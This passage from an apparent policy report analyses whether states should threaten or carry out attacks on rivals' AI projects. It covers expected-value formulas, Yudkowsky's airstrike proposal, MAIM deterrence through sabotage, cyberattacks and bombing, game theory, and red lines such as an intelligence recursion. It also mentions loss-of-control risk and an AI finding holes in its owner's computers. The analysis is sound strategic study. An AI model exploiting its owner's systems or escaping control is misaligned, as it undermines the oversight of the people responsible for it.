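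Scholars dispute what Russell meant, and he gave conflicting accounts himself. In 1953 he dismissed the story that he had supported a preventive war as a Communist invention. When John Freeman asked him about the charge in a 1959 BBC interview, he said it was "entirely true". He explained that he had expected the Russians to give way, but that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called". The philosopher Ray Perkins argued in the 1990s that Russell had favoured only a conditional threat, while another philosopher, Douglas Lackey, disagreed. The two readings may be closer than they look, since a person who sincerely makes such a threat is committed to a preventive war if it fails.

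A threat that works kills nobody, so threatening an attack can save lives in expectation even when carrying it out would not. In the original example with *p* at 1 percent, the attack would save 8 million expected lives and kill 25 million people, a net loss of 17 million, so the casualty-minimisation argument counts against it. Now suppose a government threatens the same attack and means it. If the rival gives way, assume that the threat removes the same tenth of the risk and saves the 8 million with no war. If the rival carries on, the government attacks, with an expected net loss of 17 million lives. The threat saves lives in expectation if the chance that the rival gives way is more than 17/25, or 68 percent.

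A government that cared only about the number of deaths could therefore have reason to commit itself to an attack that would kill more people than it saved. Kavka's nation was in the same position, and the reasoning has the same weakness, which is that it depends on how likely the rival is to back down. Russell thought this very likely because the Soviet Union could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. China and the United States can, so a government threatening either of them today couldn't assume that it would back down.

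The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and no nuclear war between the powers has followed. That is only weak evidence that Russell's *p* was much too high, because a world that ran a 30 percent risk of nuclear war and was lucky would look just like one that ran a 3 percent risk.

### Probabilities that nobody can measure

The same problem is worse for AI, because there is no record of past cases. Estimates of *p* vary widely. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record of predicting events) put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 percent. With the other numbers in the example unchanged, an attack prevents 40 million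 expected deaths at the first figure and about 3 million at the second. The attack itself is expected to cause 25 million deaths, so it saves lives on balance only if the first figure is used. Both figures are for AI in general, and the danger from one rival's project must be lower.

Combining several uncertain numbers increases the uncertainty. Suppose an adviser believes that *p* is between 0.4 and 10 percent, that *s* is between −0.1 and 0.3, and that *q* is between 1 and 50 percent. These ranges are not especially wide for this subject. Before counting the war, the expected effect of the attack could then be anywhere from 240 million lives saved to 80 million lives lost. The war could add between 5 million and 250 million expected deaths.

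*Refining MAIM*, an essay from Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists the same difficulties, though it represents only its author's opinions. It says that a clear cost-benefit analysis is extremely difficult because of uncertainty about the speed of AI development, the risk of losing control, the effect of sabotage and the likelihood of escalation. According to the essay, this could make governments cautious, or could make them assume the worst about a rival and attack to prevent a catastrophe they believe will otherwise happen.

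One reply is that governments can't avoid guessing, since a president who decides not to attack is also relying on a view about *p*, whether or not she writes it down. This is right, and it is a good reason to do the calculation. Doing it shows which numbers matter, and the president can make an adviser who recommends an attack say how much of the risk it would remove. But when some plausible numbers favor attacking and others favor holding back, the formula can't settle the question, and whoever picks the numbers is in effect making the decision.

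### Yudkowsky and the end of everyone

Yudkowsky thinks the numbers are nowhere near borderline. In a March 2023 article in Time magazine, he predicted that building superhuman AI under anything like present conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth. He called for governments to shut down the large clusters of AI chips, cap the computing power anyone could use to train a system, and track every chip sold. He also wanted countries to sign agreements to stop the work from moving elsewhere, and to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside the agreements built one.

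He then wrote that diplomats should make it explicit that preventing extinction by AI is "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange". He added that allied nuclear countries should be willing to run some risk of such an exchange to reduce the risk from large training runs. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* presented this as a comparison between a hypothetical danger and the likely result of his proposals.

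Many readers thought he was calling for nuclear strikes. He answered on Twitter that he had meant conventional attacks on data centres, even in a nuclear-armed country that threatened to retaliate, and that he supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. He wanted governments to accept the risk that the other side would use them. He also gave a reason for announcing the policy that does not depend on his being right about AI. If the allies believed that a Russian data centre might kill everyone, and would therefore bomb it, Russia needed to know this in advance, even if the belief was false. Otherwise each side might expect the other to back down.

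His 2026 essay applies the policy to North Korea, which he says has about 50 nuclear bombs. If North Korea stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre, he argues, the other powers should tell it to shut the data centre down, and warn that they will otherwise destroy it with conventional weapons. He doubts that North Korea would respond with a nuclear attack, since that would end badly for it. But he doesn't think the other powers should let it break an arrangement that protects all life on Earth because they fear such an attack. He wants countries to be able to predict when force would be used and avoid it, and he hopes that nobody will need to use it.

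In the formula's terms, Yudkowsky thinks that *p* is close to 1, and he wants a ban that would make *s* large. With those two values, almost any risk of war is acceptable. People who think that *p* is 5 percent can't rely on his conclusion, because it depends on his estimate of *p*.

Yudkowsky's position rests on the value of humanity's future as well as on a count of deaths. Someone on Twitter asked him how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI. He answered that enough people should survive to form a viable population, with room to spare and a sustainable food supply, because humanity would then still have a chance of reaching the stars. This assumes that losing humanity's whole future is far worse than losing almost everyone alive today. He later deleted the answer, worried that people would take it as support for a nuclear first strike.

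*D* could include future generations. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has pointed out that a billion people could live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, or about 10¹⁶ lives in total. If *D* is 10¹⁶ and the other numbers stay the same, the break-even *p* falls to one in 40 million. A government could justify bombing almost any large computer on that basis, because it could never be sure that the chance of disaster was lower than that.

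Many people think a calculation has gone wrong if it lets a tiny probability of enormous harm outweigh everything else. Defenders answer that governments rightly prepare for unlikely disasters, and that a 3 percent chance of extinction is not tiny. They have a good case at 3 percent, but an estimate of one in 40 million means very little, because nobody can tell a risk that small from one a thousand times smaller.

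The enormous number also belongs on both sides. A nuclear war might itself end humanity, through famine or the collapse of civilisation. Call the chance that it would do so *e*. Future generations then swamp everything else in the calculation, *D* cancels out, and the condition is roughly

*p* · *s* > *q* · *e*.

The attack has to prevent more risk of extinction than it creates. If *e* is 1 percent and the other numbers are unchanged from the original example, the break-even *p* is 0.5 percent, which is lower than 3 percent but far higher than one in 40 million. People who argue for an attack by citing humanity's future often forget that the war could also end that future.

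### Whose lives count

The fifth premise requires a government to count foreign deaths the same as deaths among its own people. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino used a July 2015 survey experiment to test how a representative sample of Americans weighed the two. Respondents read an invented news story in which Iran attacks an American warship in the Persian Gulf and Congress declares war. The president can send troops to march on Tehran, which would kill an estimated 20,000 American soldiers, or try to end the war by dropping a nuclear weapon on an Iranian city.

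The researchers' summary in *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?* reports that 56 percent of respondents preferred the nuclear bomb to the invasion when the bomb would kill an estimated 100,000 civilians. A separate group read that conventional bombs would kill the same number, and 67 percent preferred the air strike. In another version, the nuclear weapon would kill 2 million civilians, a hundred for every soldier saved, and about 60 percent of respondents said they would approve of the strike. The Harvard Crimson (2017) reported Sagan as saying that this was statistically no different from approval when the toll was 100,000.

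These answers are hard to explain as attempts to minimise casualties, since respondents with that aim would have chosen the invasion. Some respondents seem to have wanted to punish Iran. Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017) reports that people who believed in retribution were much more likely to support the bomb. A large majority of the bomb's supporters said that the Iranian people were partly responsible because they had not overthrown their government. Sagan and Valentino concluded that public opinion was unlikely to seriously constrain a president considering nuclear weapons during a war.

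Carpenter and Montgomery (2020) found more resistance when they repeated a key question from the study, with variations, in *The Stopping Power of Norms*. According to UMass Amherst, more than 80 percent of their respondents agreed at least somewhat that civilians should never be the object of attack. Respondents asked to think about law and ethics first were much less likely to approve of striking the city. Carpenter and Montgomery inferred that a majority would probably oppose such an attack in real life. *Breaking Bad* raises the broader concern that survey experiments may prime Americans to accept war crimes.

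The two pairs of researchers have continued to argue, but their results are compatible. Many Americans seem to oppose killing civilians on principle, but to drop that principle when a question sets it directly against American soldiers' lives. Their answer in a crisis may depend on whether they hear about the law before they hear the casualty estimates.

The Iranian story also begins with an attack on an American ship, whereas a preventive strike on a data centre would come before the rival had attacked anyone. A later survey about North Korea is closer to that case. Most respondents did not want a preventive war, but Sagan and his co-authors were disturbed by how many would accept civilian deaths. Carpenter (2019) replied in *Americans Are Shockingly Willing to Kill Civilians?* that 77 percent had opposed killing civilians with conventional or nuclear weapons, and called that reassuring.

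Governments may reply that they owe more to their own citizens than to foreigners. Perhaps they do, but then they are not minimising casualties, so they should not use the total number of lives saved to justify what they do to other countries.

Favouring one's own side can make an attack look better or worse, depending on who dies in the war. Suppose that American planners count a foreign death as a tenth of an American one. An AI catastrophe that kills everyone kills about 340 million Americans, roughly 4 percent of the total. If 100 million of the 500 million people who die in the war are American, the planners' break-even *p* doubles from about 3 percent to about 6 percent, because Americans make up a larger share of the deaths in the war than in the catastrophe. If only 5 million of the dead are American, it falls to about 2.5 percent. Planners who discount foreign lives will therefore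 be more cautious about attacking a rival that can destroy American cities, and more willing to attack one that can't retaliate.

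## Would the threat deter a rival?

A threat to attack can save lives even when the attack itself would not, provided the rival is likely enough to back down. The best-known plan for making such a threat over AI is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies training data.

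### How MAIM would work

The three present MAIM partly as a description of what states would do whether or not anyone adopted it as a policy. They think states would sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence because states have both a motive and the means. The motive is survival, which the three think is at risk whether the rival keeps control of its system or loses it. States have the means because AI projects need huge data centres that missiles can reach, and employ many people whom a foreign government could bribe, blackmail or hack. Burying a data centre would add years to its construction and would not keep out spies.

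A state would first use espionage to find out what its rival is building. It could then covertly sabotage the project, using insiders or hackers to make a training run go wrong. If that failed, it could launch an open cyberattack, for instance on a data centre's power supply. After that it could bomb the data centre, though Hendrycks and colleagues think bombing would probably be unnecessary. They call any attack on a rival's AI project a "maiming attack". The most extreme step would be to threaten things unrelated to AI, or to widen the conflict.

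Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect this situation to stay stable without help. They want governments to agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty so that each stayed vulnerable to the other's retaliation. They also want each side to explain its escalation ladder in advance, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a training run for the start of a war. They propose building large data centres far from cities, as missile silos were, and using inspections to help governments tell dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an article in TIME for a wider public, adds that the United States has to make its own threat clear.

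It is doubtful that states already live under MAIM. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, their September 2025 reply to critics, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja point out that spy agencies and military hackers need little excuse to watch a rival's AI projects and prepare attacks on its data centres. But a government can do both without threatening anyone. David Abecassis, in his MIRI essay on MAIM, asks why nobody yet sees threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress, apart from export controls. Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, wrote in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* in early 2026 that neither the United States nor China seemed to be thinking in MAIM's terms. American officials assumed they could stay ahead, and Chinese experts, by most accounts, saw no moment of profound disadvantage coming, so the motive that MAIM relies on is still mostly a forecast.

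### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) takes its name from mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which either superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. MAD deters by threatening punishment. Retaliation would not undo the first attack, but it would harm the attacker far more than the attack could benefit it. MAIM deters mainly by denial, persuading the rival that its project will fail. It becomes punishment only at the top of the escalation ladder, where a state threatens assets unrelated to AI.

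A threat of denial is in one way easier to believe than a threat of punishment, because carrying it out may still do some good. But pure denial takes away only what the rival hoped to gain, while punishment can far exceed the offence. Denial also achieves nothing if the attack fails.

Wildeford and his co-author Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, list seven conditions that made MAD work. A nuclear attack is an unmistakable event. The victim can see it coming and knows who launched it. Enough of the victim's weapons would survive for it to strike back, and its retaliation would almost certainly succeed. Nuclear weapons do not launch themselves, and governments on both sides understand all of this. Wildeford and Delaney think MAIM clearly fails four of these conditions and may fail the other three.

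Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this judges MAIM by the wrong standard. MAIM does not involve retaliation, so states do not need weapons that can survive a first strike. The prospect of sabotage may also deter a state that could never prove who was responsible. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They add that MAD succeeded even though its assumptions did not fully match reality, and that MAIM has to work only for some years, until states can verify what the others are doing.

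That is a good answer about surviving a first strike but a poor one about reliability, because a state that threatens only to disable a project depends entirely on being able to do so. Attribution also matters more than Hendrycks and Khoja allow. They want states to use early, mild attacks to warn a rival that it has crossed a line, but the warning doesn't work if the developer blames the failed training run on a software bug.

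Mazarr instead objects that MAIM inverts the logic of MAD. Nuclear deterrence depended on neither side being able to win by striking first, which let a government wait out a doubtful warning. Under MAIM, a government that waits may lose its chance to act. Mazarr therefore wants countries to hide, disperse and harden their data centres so that nobody can hope to disable them, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues want data centres to remain exposed. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making a country's own AI ecosystem more resilient instead of trying to hold back a rival's progress.

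### What the rival has to lose

The simplest objection, which Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr made in a 2025 essay for RAND, is that a country loses its AI project whether it halts the project or carries on and suffers sabotage. If the losses are about the same, the threat gives the country little reason to stop rather than carry on and hope to avoid sabotage.

The game from earlier in the report shows how much this matters. The rival's payoff was 10 if it finished its project, 0 if it stopped, and −5 if the defender struck. Let *x* be the chance that an attack comes and disables the project, and let *c* be what a successful attack costs the rival beyond the project itself. The rival's expected payoff from building is 10(1 − *x*) − *cx*, so it stops only if

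*x* > 10/(10 + *c*).

When *c* is 5, the threshold is two-thirds, as before. If sabotage only wastes some money, *c* might be 1, and the threshold rises to 91 percent. If *c* is zero, the rival has no reason to stop unless the probability is 100 percent.

Abecassis doubts that the prospect of a delay would deter a state that saw superintelligence as a possible route to permanent dominance, as Hendrycks and colleagues describe it. If the prize in the game is 100 instead of 10, the rival carries on unless the attack is more than 95 percent likely to succeed, even with *c* at 5. But Abecassis allows that leaders often dislike risk, so a high chance of losing an enormous investment might stop them even if the expected payoff favoured going ahead.

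The strongest point in Hendrycks and Khoja's reply is that the threat need not apply to all AI development. MAIM would apply it to especially risky methods, above all intelligence recursion, to push the rival towards safer ones. A rival that complied would keep most of its AI industry. Suppose that slower, safer development is worth 4 to the rival, and that a successful attack would leave it with nothing. It would then avoid recursion if an attack were more than 60 percent likely to succeed, even if it faced no further punishment.

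However, this works only if the attack takes away more than the recursion. If hackers spoil the forbidden project and leave everything else running, the rival falls back to 4, which is what it would have had by complying, so the original objection applies again. Making maiming attacks more precise makes them safer but weakens the deterrent. A bomb would deter better because it would also destroy computers the rival uses for permitted work, but it is far more likely to start a war.

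Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that MAIM is useful against a rival that refuses to stop. Protecting a project from sabotage takes resources away from research, even if no one attacks. A government that hardens its data centres, rejects inspections and ignores early attacks also confirms its belligerent intentions, and other states "could then justifiably consider sober next steps".

Slowing a rival down may be worthwhile, but it is not the same as deterring it. A government might harden its data centres simply because it had heard the threat, so hardening is weak evidence of belligerence. The "next steps" presumably include heavier attacks, which is where Abecassis expects MAIM to lead. If sabotage cannot guarantee that a project will fail, a state that wants to deter must also threaten punishment, which carries a much higher risk of uncontrolled escalation.

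### Whether the attack would work, or come at all

Critics also doubt that a state could rely on sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a developer could rebuild a destroyed data centre, move its training elsewhere or spread it over many sites. Abecassis adds that engineers watch training runs closely and can go back to the last good version when something goes wrong. He writes that Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed uranium centrifuges in Iran, probably affected only 11 percent of the machines it could have. In the tabletop exercises he describes, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotage each other's AI projects, and both keep going at a slower pace. He has not yet seen even kinetic strikes halt AI development in a game, though he admits the sample is small.

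Hendrycks and Khoja reply that AI projects are currently very exposed. Data centres are too large and give off too much heat to go underground easily, most laboratories have lax security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Fixing all this would take a developer a long time and make it less competitive. These are good reasons to expect an attack to do damage, but they do not show that it would reach the 60 or 90 percent reliability that deterrence requires in the game. A rival that expects to recover will also discount the damage.

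The rival must also believe that the attack would come. Wildeford and Delaney think the threat of retaliation might deter the attack. They note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders would have to consider that risk before sabotaging an American project, and might prefer to accept the risks of an American superintelligence.

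Hendrycks and Khoja cite a similar American threat as evidence that a deterrent can work without a precise red line. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said exactly how destructive, yet no rival has taken down the power grid. But if this threat deters attacks on the grid, it may deter attacks on data centres too. China could try attacks too small to provoke such a response, but these are the least likely to stop an AI project.

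A country that leads in AI can also commit itself in advance. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States could commit to massive retaliation for any maiming attack, though they call this risky. If China had already committed to attacking, the two commitments would conflict in the way Schelling feared.

### A rival that finishes first

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr saw a further problem, which Mazarr repeated in 2026. A country that reaches superintelligence before anyone attacks it could use the superintelligence to prevent the attack. This gives a country that is still developing superintelligence one more reason to hurry.

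Hendrycks and Khoja do not directly answer whether the threat would deter a rival. Their closest answer is their reply to Abecassis, who thinks an intelligence recursion might move too fast for other states to respond. They say most projections allow months to years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, which would leave plenty of time to disrupt the recursion.

Months might be enough time for one cyberattack, but they might not be enough for a government to notice the recursive self-improvement, persuade itself that the danger is real and then escalate in steps, giving the rival a chance to back down at each one. Escalating gradually reduces the risk of war but gives the rival more time to finish. The rival's defences could also improve in the meantime, because an AI system does not have to be superintelligent to find weaknesses in its owner's computers.

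Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly and through many small steps, with no single moment that gives one country absolute dominance. In that case, no country would suddenly gain a veto or face a sudden danger that could justify an attack. MAIM requires the leader to move fast enough to pull decisively ahead, but slowly enough for its rivals to notice and act. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, puts this pace at months to years.

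### Delaney's three claims

Delaney's essay breaks the case for MAIM into three claims and gives a rough probability for each. He assumes for simplicity that the United States leads and that China makes the threats, though he thinks Russia might have even more reason to attack because it cannot compete in AI.

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 percent).
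2. If so, China will take action against American AI projects that delays them by at least six months (about 60 percent).
3. If it does, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60 percent).

Multiplying these gives about 25 percent. To reach even odds, each claim would have to be about 79 percent likely.

Delaney supports the first claim with the familiar arguments about a runaway lead and a loss of control. But he notes that China's nuclear weapons might still protect it. Beijing also might not see the danger in time, because more influential figures in China than in America seem to doubt that the present kind of AI will lead to superintelligence.

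The second claim depends on how much China fears American dominance compared with American retaliation. A promise from Washington to respect Chinese sovereignty would be hard to believe, because nothing could hold the United States to it afterwards. As one remedy, Delaney suggests designing the American system to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build a replacement without that safeguard. He thinks the United States might be unwilling to accept such a tight constraint. China might also decide that it could keep up by copying or stealing American models, in which case it would have no need to attack.

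On the third claim, Delaney thinks the American public would care much more about avoiding a nuclear war than about dominating the world. China could also make a settlement easier by limiting its own AI development. But American leaders might think China was bluffing, since it has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, or they might refuse to look weak.

Delaney gives the second and third claims the same probability. The third looks weaker, because it requires a government to give up a project just after an enemy attack, when the public would be angriest. Doubt about the third claim also makes the second less likely, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back.

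The 25 percent is not quite an estimate of whether the threat would deter, because Delaney defines the second claim as true only if attacks have already delayed American projects by six months. The chance of such a delay is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 percent, whatever Washington does next. Strictly, deterrence would mean that the United States chose not to race because it expected an attack. Delaney mentions this possibility but gives no separate figure for it. Someone who thinks American leaders would see the danger early could reasonably put the chance of success above 25 percent.

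Delaney separates this forecast from the question of whether MAIM is desirable, which he says depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how hard it is to make superintelligence safe, and how one values a future shared with China. People who favour MAIM might want American laboratories to stop short of the strongest cybersecurity, so that rivals can monitor their work and disable it without missiles. Those who want the United States to win might instead want it to harden its data centres and commit to severe retaliation.

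### RAND's equilibrium model

Each government's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (RAND, 2026) models the race between the United States and China as a series of games. The simplest is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two captured criminals does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both kept quiet than if both betrayed each other.

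In Root's version, mutual cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. If both sides choose sabotage, neither can gain by changing its own choice alone. "Sabotage" means disrupting the rival's project while continuing one's own. The middle column of the table illustrates this with invented payoffs, ranked as in a prisoner's dilemma, with the American payoff first in each pair.

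| | Prisoner's dilemma | With a shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| US sabotages, China cooperates | 4, 0 | 2, −2 |
| US cooperates, China sabotages | 0, 4 | −2, 2 |
| Both sabotage | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |

If China cooperates, the United States gets 4 from sabotage and 3 from cooperating. If China sabotages, the United States gets 1 from sabotage and 0 from cooperating. Sabotage is therefore better for the United States either way. The same is true for China, so both sabotage and get 1, when they could have had 3 by cooperating.

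The two governments in this game sabotage each other's AI projects, but neither holds back its own for fear of sabotage. The players in Abecassis's tabletop exercises behave in much the same way. Root's result therefore supports the claim that states would attack each other's AI projects, but not that the prospect of attack would make them stop their own.

Root then adds repeated play, the possibility of preemptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, and finds that each makes the competition worse. Wonder weapons make getting ahead more valuable, and the possibility of preemptive strikes gives a government that expects an attack a reason to attack first.

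Repetition often helps cooperation, but it restrains a government only if that government expects to face the same rival, with similar power, after it has cheated. Suppose that each side in the table cooperates until the other sabotages it, and then sabotages in every later round. Cooperation can last if the chance of another round is always at least one third, because a single payoff of 4 is not worth losing the later payoffs of 3. But if sabotaging a trusting rival brings a decisive lead worth 20 and ends the game, cooperation can last only if that chance is at least 85 percent.

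Root's last extension adds the cumulative risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation, which could make cooperation possible. A danger that lowers both sides' payoffs by 2 in every outcome doesn't change their incentives, because neither side can reduce it by acting differently. In the right-hand column, however, both sides lose 2 unless both cooperate. Cooperation is now the best response to cooperation (3 against 2), while sabotage is still the best response to sabotage (−1 against −2), so either mutual cooperation or mutual sabotage can be an equilibrium.

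Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the real race has this form, which it calls a trust dilemma. It starts from the assumptions that might lead the United States to race: superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and states put survival first. It concludes that these assumptions also make racing extremely dangerous, because racing raises the risks of a great-power war and of losing control. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that in a stag hunt, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, both sides prefer cooperation as long as each can be sure of the other.

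A model like Root's can show that two governments will sabotage each other without malice or stupidity if both rank the outcomes as in a prisoner's dilemma. It cannot show that they do rank them that way, and subtracting 2 from three of the four outcomes was enough to change the answer. It also treats each country as a single player, although private companies make many of the important decisions in the United States. Whoever sets the payoffs must also assume how well sabotage works, which is one of the main points MAIM's supporters and critics disagree about.

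In the shared-risk game, a government should cooperate if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do so. Hendrycks and Khoja believe threats of sabotage would help governments cooperate, because wary governments will not accept a halt in AI development unless they can detect cheating and stop it. The threat would then enforce an agreement that both sides already preferred. Mazarr instead expects threats to encourage secrecy and paranoia, which would make each side less sure that the other will cooperate. The effect depends largely on whether governments can see what their rivals are doing, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues this is harder than MAIM's supporters admit.

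## How would anyone know the line had been crossed?

A government that has bound itself to attack when a rival crosses a line must be able to tell when that happens. Early signs of a dangerous project, such as a very large data centre, are easy to see, but many harmless projects share them. Later signs are more specific, but they leave less time to respond, and some appear only inside a company. The triggers strategists discuss are a large training run, a measured capability, the start of an intelligence recursion, and deployment.

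### Four possible triggers

| Trigger | What an outsider could observe | Time left to act | Harmless projects that would set it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large training run | Buildings, power supply and chip purchases, but not what the chips are computing | Probably months or years | Most frontier models so far, and perhaps big cloud services |
| Measured capability | Little, unless the model is public or someone inside reports on it | Unclear, because the capability already exists | Programming assistants and cybersecurity tools |
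| Start of a recursion | Little without spies or inspectors | Disputed: from days to years | Few under a strict definition, many under a loose one |
| Deployment | Public releases, but not use inside the company | Little or none | Nearly every commercial release |

Satellites help most with large training runs. Delaney notes in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* that outsiders can estimate a data centre's capacity from satellite images and public information, but have far more difficulty finding out which algorithms it runs. The European Union already uses a computing threshold, though only for regulation. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above that level, and none had caused a catastrophe.

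A computing threshold can also miss a dangerous project that needs less computing because its algorithms are better. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost considerably less to develop than American frontier models, partly because of better algorithms. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold, writing in AI Frontiers, reports that senior American policymakers professed surprise. He wants intelligence agencies to track new algorithms, model designs and more efficient ways of learning from data, as well as chips and buildings. But satellite photographs can't reveal an idea for a better algorithm. Arnold also describes the opposite mistake, in which American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and infer that it is racing to build superintelligence, when the chips are for a national cloud computing service.

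Testing what a model can do would measure the danger more directly. An appendix to *Superintelligence Strategy* lists highly sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research as critical capabilities. Abecassis, in his essay for MIRI, explains why a foreign government would struggle to detect them. Even developers cannot predict how good their next model will be at, say, finding weaknesses in software. A model's abilities can also grow after its main training, when engineers refine it or connect it to tools. A company that only wants a better programming assistant will probably also make it better at AI research, because the skills overlap.

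Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, shows why it is hard to tell whether a line has been crossed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the model found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities in the first weeks of a project called Glasswing. The project was meant to help defenders, who then could not patch the holes fast enough. A rival with a red line for cyberattack could reasonably have decided that Anthropic had crossed it, because the same skill finds holes to exploit. The model's abilities were also hard to measure. METR, a group that tests AI models, could say only that Mythos Preview managed tasks of at least 16 hours, because its tests could not reliably measure anything longer.

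A public release is visible to everyone, but it may come too late to serve as a trigger, and a dangerous system might never be released. Anthropic's charts mark when its staff got access to Mythos Preview separately from the model's release. A company that wanted to start an intelligence recursion would only have to deploy its model internally. Delaney expects outsiders to have more trouble judging a rival's capabilities once developers keep their best models in-house for longer.

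Abecassis would therefore move the line much earlier, to making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres. Other governments could watch for these activities, but the earlier line would delay some of the benefits of AI. The United States and China have also both been building such data centres for years, so a government that adopted this trigger on its own would have to attack immediately. The trigger makes more sense as a rule that everyone accepts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes an agreement that would halt dangerous advances while keeping today's safe applications available.

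### Whether the line has to be clear

Hendrycks's most frequent example of a red line is an intelligence recursion, which he describes as thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. Abecassis objects that a government that waits until a rival has deployed automated researchers is reacting at the last possible moment, and fears that a recursion might move too fast to answer. A system that can write software on its own might soon afterwards be designing a weapon that disables a nuclear arsenal.

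His other objection is that the approach to a recursion may be too gradual. A developer can hand over a little more of its research to AI each month without any one change looking big enough to justify an attack. Strategists call this problem salami slicing, and Wildeford and Delaney make the same criticism. The two objections are compatible, since a very fast finish could follow a slow approach.

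Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr at RAND also saw no obvious threshold for an attack, and doubted that intelligence about a rival's progress could be reliable enough to justify a war. They warned that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in a passage that Mazarr quotes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer both criticisms in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. On speed, they say that inspections could help governments enforce earlier red lines if their estimate of months to years proves too optimistic. On clarity, they argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. Laws that require people to act "reasonably" influence behaviour without defining the word, and governments could explain their intentions to each other as the technology develops. Delaney supports this view with a military example. Nobody has specified exactly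 what a Russian jet would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, yet Russia is probably more careful than it would be if it knew that nobody would shoot.

This ambiguity can make a rival cautious, but it doesn't help the government that made the threat decide when to carry it out. Radar shows NATO where the jet is, so the only uncertainty is how NATO will respond. With AI, the government may not know whether the line has been crossed. Courts decide what was reasonable after hearing both sides, and they build up precedents, but a president deciding whether to bomb a laboratory would have no such hearing and no precedents to rely on.

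A government could instead set an exact threshold in secret and stay vague in public. This would preserve the benefits of ambiguity, but its analysts would still have to find out what was happening inside the laboratory. MAIM's proponents expect the threat of attack to give states leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis thinks this is circular, because the threat depends on a red line that nobody can monitor until inspections begin. He thinks states could avoid this problem by threatening things unrelated to dangerous AI, but the target would have good reason to resist such blackmail.

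Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a red line can be too vague. They say that "AGI", for example, means so little as a threshold that threatening sabotage over it would not shape a rival's expectations. If they are right, a commitment to stop China from developing AGI, the aim of the exercise Stokes recommended, would be a poor basis for deterrence.

### What the laboratories reported in 2026

Anthropic's own figures allow a partial test of the claim that governments would have months or years. Its Claude models wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code the company added to its codebase before February 2025, and more than 80 percent by May 2026. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended programming tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 percent, though another copy of Claude judged the results. Staff still chose which problems to work on, and the company said that AI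 was not yet designing its own successors, so Anthropic had not crossed the line on Hendrycks's strict definition.

This gives some support to Hendrycks and Khoja, since the change took more than a year and a rival could read about it on Anthropic's website. But the figures describe the approach to a recursion, and are little evidence of how long the recursion itself would last. They also fit Abecassis's prediction of smooth progress with no obvious place to draw a line. If a government had decided in 2024 to treat "AI writes most of a leading laboratory's code" as the start of a recursion, the test would have seemed demanding, but Anthropic met it within about two years without producing a superintelligence.

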